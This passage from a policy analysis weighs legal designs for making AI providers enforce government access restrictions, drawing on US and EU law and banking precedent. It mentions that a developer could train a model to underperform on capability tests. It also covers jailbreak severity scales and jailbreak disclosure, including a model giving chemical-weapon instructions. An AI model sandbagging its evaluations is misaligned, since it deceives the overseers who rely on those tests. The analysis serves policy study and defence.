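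"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for officials' approval before the model's general launch. It is less clear that the term fits every advanced model, because this is one case and the rules are secret. A formal licence could protect companies better than an informal request. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a state that licenses films must decide quickly, allow prompt court review, and bear the burden of justifying a ban. If courts treated AI models as speech, a licensing statute would probably need similar safeguards, which an informal request lacks.

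### How European law differs

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also mainly binds public authorities, but EU legislation gives people procedural rights against companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers intermediary services, which carry or store information for their users. Lawmakers adopted it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its categories fit chatbots poorly.

| DSA rule | Services it covers | Does it apply to a private chat with an AI model? |
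|---|---|---|
| Governments may not require general monitoring of users' information | All intermediary services | Perhaps to the prompts and files a provider stores, less clearly to the model's answers |
| The company must give reasons when it removes content or suspends an account over it | Hosting services, which store users' information | Perhaps, if storing conversations counts as hosting |
| Users can complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public | Usually not, though it might apply to custom chatbots that users publish |

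The monitoring ban stops governments from making a company search everything in case something is illegal. In 2011, under an earlier version of the rule, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made the Belgian internet provider Scarlet filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. Courts can still order a company to block specific material, and companies can scan voluntarily. American law is almost the reverse, since a compulsory search may be lawful there if it is reasonable.

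A provider outside the DSA's categories would have neither the Act's duty to give reasons nor its protection against monitoring duties. A provider inside them would have to give reasons only when it acts because a user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. That duty would not help someone refused an account because of their nationality or their employer's owners.

When an EU country's authorities order a hosting service to remove something illegal, the service must tell the affected user about the order, the reasons for it and how to challenge it. This requirement makes it harder for the government to conceal its role in the removal, but it does not cover informal requests.

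The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers AI providers whether or not the DSA does. It generally forbids decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that the law authorizes with safeguards. Under the first two, the person can insist that a human review the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that sold AI providers risk scores for their users might face the same rule. Losing a tool needed for work might be serious enough for the rule to apply, though losing a chatbot used to write birthday messages probably would not be.

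The GDPR also limits what a provider can collect. It gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions and ethnic origin, and to face scans used to identify someone, all of which could appear in a profile of a risky user. A company can process data to meet a legal duty, but the duty must come from EU law or the law of a member state. An American order to check Europeans' nationality would not be enough, so the provider would need another justification, such as its own legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against its users' rights.

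### Do users lose protection they would otherwise have had?

Critics often argue that deputizing companies lets governments avoid accountability. They say officials who enforced a restriction themselves would owe people reasons, a hearing and respect for their constitutional rights, and that users lose these protections when a company enforces it instead. This argument depends on three claims.

The government often owes people much less protection in national security matters than in a criminal case, where a prosecutor has to prove the crime in court. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Before a court ruled against the government in 2014, Americans who could not board a plane had no official way to find out whether they were on the no-fly list. Foreign users of Fable 5 would have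 had little chance to object even if Commerce had excluded each of them personally.

**Companies don't have to provide them.** This is largely true under US law. Some companies offer appeals anyway, as Anthropic does for its identity checks, but they can stop offering them. A company can also challenge the government on its users' behalf, and has far more money for lawyers than they do, but it may not want to. Anthropic negotiated over the June order instead of suing, and one of its customers filed the lawsuit. In Europe, the DSA and the GDPR require companies to provide some of these protections.

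If companies did not do most everyday screening, officials would not do it themselves. Suppose a statute leads a provider to close 100,000 accounts a year, 10% of them by mistake. An agency with 50 staff, each able to handle 100 cases a year with proper hearings, could close only 5,000. If it made mistakes in 1% of those, it would wrongly exclude 50 people instead of 10,000, but it would stop only 4,950 violators instead of 90,000.

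Most of the provider's users in this example lost an account that no official would have had time to close, so they did not lose a hearing they would otherwise have had. Critics can still object, because the cost of hearings limits how many people a government can exclude and pushes it to concentrate on the clearest cases, and deputizing companies removes that limit. Whether this is bad depends on how much harm the other 85,050 violators would have done and how much an account was worth to the people excluded by mistake.

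The reason officials would not have acted themselves also matters. If hearings are too expensive, deputizing companies may be a reasonable way to enforce a legitimate law. But sometimes officials use a company because the law does not let them act directly, as the commission in *Bantam Books* did. Operation Choke Point drew similar criticism because it pressured banks that served lawful businesses.

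GPT-5.6 is closer to this second kind of case. With only one company and about 20 customers to consider, the government could easily have given reasons and heard objections. According to Just Security, however, it could not have imposed a general permit system without authority from Congress, and the executive order claimed no such authority.

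## Rules that limit the damage

Lawmakers who want AI providers to enforce a restriction can write the duty in many ways. These designs differ in which mistakes they reduce, what they cost, who could abuse them and whether anyone has tried them. Most of the practical evidence comes from banking, where governments have spent years trying to bring back honest customers whom banks had dropped.

### Protecting companies that do the checks

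Under a safe harbour, a provider that takes specified steps owes nothing if a wrongdoer still gets through. In the earlier example, a provider facing a $300,000 fine for each foreign national would have kept Fable 5 switched off even with a passport check that stopped 99.9% of them. If the law had protected any provider that used such a check, the provider would not have been fined for the remaining 0.1% and could have readmitted verified Americans.

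A safe harbour with a badly chosen condition can make over-compliance worse. US copyright law, for example, protects hosts from liability if they remove material after a complaint, which encourages them to remove too much. An AI safe harbour could instead depend on how accurate the provider's checks are. A regulator might require a safety classifier to catch at least 95% of the harmful requests in a secret test and block no more than 0.5% of the legitimate ones, so that a provider could not pass by refusing every request.

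FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a possible starting list, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built the list entirely from defenses that some developers already use. Any such list will become outdated as attackers adapt, and a company that meets it has little legal reason to do more. Large providers could also lobby for requirements that only they can afford.

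US regulators are moving towards something like a safe harbour for banks. A rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would limit certain penalties to the most serious failures and make banking regulators consult FinCEN first. FinCEN accepts that an effective programme need not prevent every minor misuse, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. In July the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule, aimed at "significant or systemic" failures (Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026)).

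These rules were still proposals in late October, so they cannot yet have changed whom banks serve. They could help small customers by letting banks spend less on checking them. But a bank could also use its new discretion to call a whole class of customers risky and drop them, and FinCEN's summary of the changes contains nothing that would make dropping them more expensive.

The FATF has for years told countries to match their checks to the risk, yet banks went on cutting off customers and foreign partners. In February 2025, FATF (2025) changed its first recommendation to put more weight on proportionality and on simpler checks for low-risk customers. Countries could previously forbid simplified checks altogether, according to *Women Bear Cost of Underutilizing FATF’s Risk-Based Approach* by CGAP, which works on poor people's access to finance. CGAP says the promise of the risk-based approach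 has "not fully materialized yet". For example, some women fail a bank's checks because their names are not on the household's utility bills.

The number of adults without an account fell from about 2.5 billion in 2011 to about 1.3 billion in 2024, according to the World Bank. FATF deserves little credit for this, because much of the fall came from mobile money and government campaigns, and all of it came before the 2025 changes.

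### Limiting the duty to dangerous abilities

A law could require identity checks only for access to the abilities that make a model unusually dangerous. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, 50,000 of whom want help with advanced security testing. If each check costs $5, checking everyone costs $50 million, while checking only those 50,000 costs $250,000. If one user in ten cannot or will not show identification, checking everyone drives a million people off the service. With the limited check, 5,000 people lose access to help with advanced security testing but can still use everything else.

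The government would have to decide which AI abilities the rules cover. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 US policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the US sorts nuclear facilities and biological laboratories by hazard. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Independent examiners would check that companies complied.

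A narrow duty does not address ordinary fraud or harassment. Officials could stretch "dangerous" to cover topics they dislike, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. An ability may also become easy to get, so the law should end the duty unless officials can show that the ability is still hard to get.

The vetted-access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI already follow this approach voluntarily, which shows that it is workable, though without published error rates.

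### Making wrongful refusals expensive

Providers refuse too many people because refusing costs them so little, so a direct remedy is to charge them for mistakes. If a provider must pay w to each legitimate user it refuses, it will refuse someone only when the expected liability pL exceeds roughly m + w, instead of m alone. In the earlier example, m was $50, the user's benefit was $450 and a misuse cost $10 million. Setting w at $450 raises the provider's cutoff from a 5 in a million chance of misuse to 50 in a million, which is the best cutoff for society.

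Paying wrongly refused users creates two problems. If only one in ten makes a claim, the payment has to be $4,500 to have the same effect, which would attract banned spammers as well as honest users. The provider can also lose money on every user, whether it serves or refuses them. A user with a 20-in-a-million risk of misuse brings in $50 and creates $200 of expected liability, so serving them loses $150, while refusing them loses $450. The provider would do better not to operate in that country at all. Reducing the penalty for missed misuse, through a safe harbour or a lower fine, avoids the second problem.

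The European Union chose a different remedy for banks and gave customers a right to an account. *Directive 2014/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) entitles consumers who live legally in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, to an account with basic features such as transfers and a payment card. A bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application, and it must normally give written reasons for a refusal.

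The directive's recitals also say that banks must not use money-laundering rules as a pretext to turn away less profitable customers, and that the cost or difficulty of a check does not justify a refusal (Mondaq (2026)).

A Slovenian case tested how far the right to a basic account goes. In 2022 a bank refused one to a man because he was on a US sanctions list. No court had convicted him of the conduct behind the listing, and the EU, the UN and Slovenia had not sanctioned him. On June 11, 2026, the EU's top court held that the listing alone did not justify refusal and that the bank had to assess his individual risk (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banking services* (2026)). The law firm Skadden's *European Court of Justice* (2026) points out that the bank may still refuse if its assessment shows that it cannot manage the risk with measures proportionate to its size. A small bank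 could therefore still refuse him, but it would have to explain why.

Banks across the EU opened nearly two million basic accounts in 2023 and refused 24,545 applications, or 1.2%, according to the European Commission's *Rapport från kommissionen om sammanställning av specifika betalkontorelaterade uppgifter från medlemsstater* (2025). That rate is artificially low because Romania and Greece counted ordinary accounts as well. Without those two countries, it is about 2.5%.

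The overall refusal rate for basic accounts moved between 0.9% and 1.6% from 2018 to 2023, with no clear trend. In Spain it doubled in a year, from 8.3% to 16.7%, and in France it rose from 7.9% in 2021 to 15.1% in 2023. Some refusals were proper because the applicant already had an account or lived outside the EU, but money-laundering checks were also among the main reasons. Countries collect the data differently, and the European Commission doesn't know how many people hold a basic account, so it cannot tell whether the right to one has reduced exclusion.

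The refusal rate also leaves out people who never make a proper application. The German consumer federation vzbv (2025) found that banks don't always open an account for vulnerable customers who don't use the words "basic bank account". The campaign group Finance Watch (2024) called the number of people without accounts persistently high. ECNL (2026), a European center for nonprofit law, surveyed activists in exile. Of those surveyed, 27% reported difficulty opening a personal account and 52% reported difficulty opening one for their organization. The right covers only consumers, which might explain part of the gap, but organizations are also harder to check.

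The court accepted that a basic account carries less risk of money laundering because it has few features, so the bank has less reason to refuse it. An AI provider could likewise offer a version of its model without the dangerous abilities to anyone it cannot verify. A user refused by mistake would then lose only some features instead of the whole service.

### Reasons and appeals

Appeals correct mistakes only for people who use them. Suppose a provider wrongly closes 10,000 accounts a year, 5% of those users appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The provider restores 500 accounts and leaves 9,500 closed. Counter notices under US copyright law have the same weakness because few users send them.

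Explanations still make appeals easier and leave a record that a regulator can inspect. A regulator that reviewed a random sample of 1,000 closures could estimate the error rate without waiting for complaints. The main objection is that a detailed explanation shows wrongdoers what to avoid. Telling a user that the company doubts their passport does little harm, but telling them which phrase triggered a classifier might help them evade it.

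Banks face a stricter version of this problem because they must keep their suspicious activity reports secret. In September 2026, US regulators said in a joint statement that banks may tell a customer that an account closure could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask about the purpose of a payment, as long as they don't disclose the report (Morrison Foerster). The statement did not change the law, but banks that had said nothing out of caution may now say more. The EU's proposed Payment Services Regulation would require banks that refuse payment firms to explain why, and the firms could appeal to a national authority (Vixio's *Increased Awareness Fails To Quash EU’s De-Risking Practices, EBA Finds*).

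### Identity checks that the state provides

If the state runs or pays for identity checks, a provider no longer has to drop customers who pay less than it costs to check them. The saving is largest for free users and small accounts. The provider also doesn't have to store copies of customers' passports. But the state cannot certify what someone intends to do with a model.

India offers the best evidence that cheap identity checks can reduce exclusion. The government gave more than a billion people a digital identity, Aadhaar, which banks could use to check customers cheaply. The World Bank found that the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017. Cheap identity checks explain only part of this rise, because the government was also pressing banks to open accounts for the poor, and about half of the accounts were inactive in 2017. Aadhaar has also excluded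 some people, who lost food rations when fingerprint readers failed to recognize them.

The state could abuse a system of identity checks more easily than a company could. If every login passed through a government server, officials would learn who used which AI service and could shut one person out of all of them. A digital wallet on the user's phone can avoid this by proving a fact about the user to the provider without telling the government. EU law requires member states to offer such wallets by the end of 2026. But a wallet doesn't help people whose government won't issue them identity documents.

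### Reports that police can use

To reduce useless reports, Takáts proposed lower fines or a fee for each report. A law could also limit the duty to report to cases of serious danger. But a strict threshold may be wrong for the worst crimes. Suppose a police check costs $2,000, counting the harm to an innocent person, and has a one-in-ten chance of stopping a planned attack that would do $50 million of damage. A report is then worth making if the chance that the user is planning the attack is more than 1 in 2,500.

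That holds only while police have time for every report. When they don't, a weak report can displace a strong one. A better rule might let providers report some doubtful cases but require them to include the whole conversation and state how serious and how certain they think each danger is. Police could then start with the most urgent reports. They would also have to tell providers the outcome of each report, so reviewers could learn which warning signs matter.

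NCMEC gives providers some feedback by labelling reports that contain too little to act on, while banks get much less. Feedback takes police time, and officials could use it to steer providers towards reporting people whom the law doesn't cover.

### Time to comply

A notice period gives a provider time to separate the people an order covers from everyone else. Anthropic had about 90 minutes in June, while the November rule gave 90 days to data centers that already served Chinese customers. Notice puts almost no burden on the provider, but a spy could keep using the model throughout the period, and a company that wants to distill the model could rush to collect more of its answers.

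Real emergencies may need an immediate order, but lawmakers could limit its scope. Officials who worried about Fable 5's ability to attack computers could have ordered Anthropic to block security work for all users while it fixed the bypass. This would have been feasible because a provider can tighten an existing classifier the same day. Security professionals would have been unable to use the model for that work for two or three weeks, but translators, students and most programmers could have kept using it. The law could also make an emergency order expire after 14 days unless officials gave evidence to a court.

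### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Officials also need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify an order. They could use the 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has four criteria: capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

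Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Reviewers may raise the final level, for example when a flaw will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it.

Capability gain is the most useful criterion for a legislator because it separates what a model adds from what anyone can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

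The scale would be a poor test of whether a provider broke the law. It measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, but negligence depends on how careful the company was, and even a careful company can suffer a severe jailbreak. A stranger can also raise the score overnight by posting the technique online, even if the provider's conduct hasn't changed.

Adding up the scores can also rank a minor jailbreak above a serious one. If each criterion runs from 0 to 4, a public trick that gives beginners slight help with many easy attacks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4, or 13. A secret one that lets experts carry out a single devastating kind of attack might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0, or 6. Reviewers could raise the second score but couldn't lower the first, so a court or regulator that relied on the total might react too strongly to minor jailbreaks.

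*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government rate each reported jailbreak. The Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Security Agency would reproduce the jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would judge how many kinds of request it works for, whether it keeps working over long tasks, how dangerous the abilities it unlocks are, and how many people could obtain it. The response would depend on the danger, ranging from a simple fix to limiting access to verified users to a complete shutdown.

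Government testing would keep providers from grading their own products too leniently. Officials could still exaggerate a danger to punish a company they dislike, so a court would need to see the test results. Either scale could still be a condition for emergency orders. For instance, officials might have to show that a jailbreak gives attackers something no widely available model can. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would not have met that condition, and the shutdown would not have happened.

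### Protecting people who look for weaknesses

A scale helps only if researchers report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe why they might not. Testing a model for dangerous answers breaks most companies' terms of use, and the legal protections companies offer security researchers often exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign agreements that can silence them indefinitely. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

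Companies have a legal reason to ignore reports of flaws, because a record that they knew about a flaw could later help someone prove negligence. The law could remove that reason by protecting a company that fixes a reported flaw within a set time. It could also protect researchers who report promptly, use no real victims' systems or data, and keep the method confidential until the company has had time to respond. A criminal might claim to be a researcher after being caught, but would find it hard to explain why they hadn't reported the flaw before then.

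Computer security has used similar arrangements for decades. Since 1988 a center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, passed them to the affected companies and coordinated publication after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an equivalent for AI. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, so a statute would have to.

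This is one of the cheaper reforms, and it reduces both kinds of mistake, because a provider that better understands its model's real weaknesses can block fewer harmless requests and stop more dangerous ones. Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks, opened after the June order, already lets researchers report without a confidentiality agreement and publish later, but it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

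### Prosecuting users, or controlling materials

Governments could also prosecute wrongdoers themselves instead of making providers enforce the restrictions. Prosecutors must prove a crime in court, so they punish few innocent people, but they miss most offenders and act after the harm is done. Prosecution therefore suits fraud better than attacks by people who live abroad or expect to die carrying them out. Police would still need providers' records, but they could get a warrant for one suspect's conversations without making a company judge everyone's.

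For biological weapons, the state can instead control a physical step. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that make it to order. Since 2009, members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have compared orders with databases of dangerous organisms and checked their customers. These suppliers are gatekeepers too, but their job is easier than an AI provider's, because a DNA sequence reveals much more about a project than a question does and the customers are mostly laboratories with a record of their work. The checks also don't affect people who only ask questions, such as a student who asks a chatbot how viruses spread.

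DNA screening could also let AI providers use looser classifiers. In the earlier example, raising the share of harmful requests a classifier caught from 90% to 99% meant wrongly blocking 40,000 more legitimate requests per million. If DNA suppliers independently stopped nine in ten of the attackers who got past the looser classifier, the two checks together would also stop 99%, without the extra refusals. This works only against attackers who have to buy DNA, and it does nothing against cyberattacks.

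The screening has gaps. Not every supplier belongs to the consortium, and the US framework of 2024 applied only to buyers with federal research funding. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned toxin genes could get past screening software. Updated software caught about 97% of the most worrying versions. A law requiring every supplier to screen would close the first gap and inconvenience far fewer people than identity checks for every chatbot user.

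### The designs side by side

| Design | Mistake it mainly reduces | Main cost | Who could abuse it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for specified checks | Wrongful refusals | Checks go out of date | Large firms that shape the list | Copyright law rewarded removal; bank reform is too new to judge |
| Duty only for dangerous abilities | Wrongful refusals | Ordinary misuse continues | Officials who stretch the definition | Voluntary programmes, no error rates |
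| Penalty for wrongful refusal | Wrongful refusals | Providers may leave the market | Banned users who file false claims | Little tried |
| Right to a basic service | Complete exclusion | Providers must serve unprofitable users | Banks or providers that invoke risk too readily | EU refusal rate has not fallen |
| Reasons and appeals | Wrongful refusals, after the event | Staff time | Wrongdoers who learn the rules | Few people appeal |
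| State-run identity checks | Refusals due to cost | Public money | Officials who track users | Helped in India, with some new exclusion |
| Graded reports with feedback | False reports | Police time | Officials who want more reports | Partial success with child abuse reports |
| Notice period | Sudden shutdowns | Misuse continues meanwhile | Spies and distillers | 90 days for data centers in 2026 |
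| Protection for researchers | Both kinds | Low | Criminals who pose as researchers | Long record in computer security |
| Prosecution of users | Wrongful refusals | Slow, and misses most offenders | Prosecutors | Standard for most crimes |
| DNA screening | Missed biological attacks | Delays for laboratories | Suppliers that screen carelessly | Mostly voluntary since 2009 |
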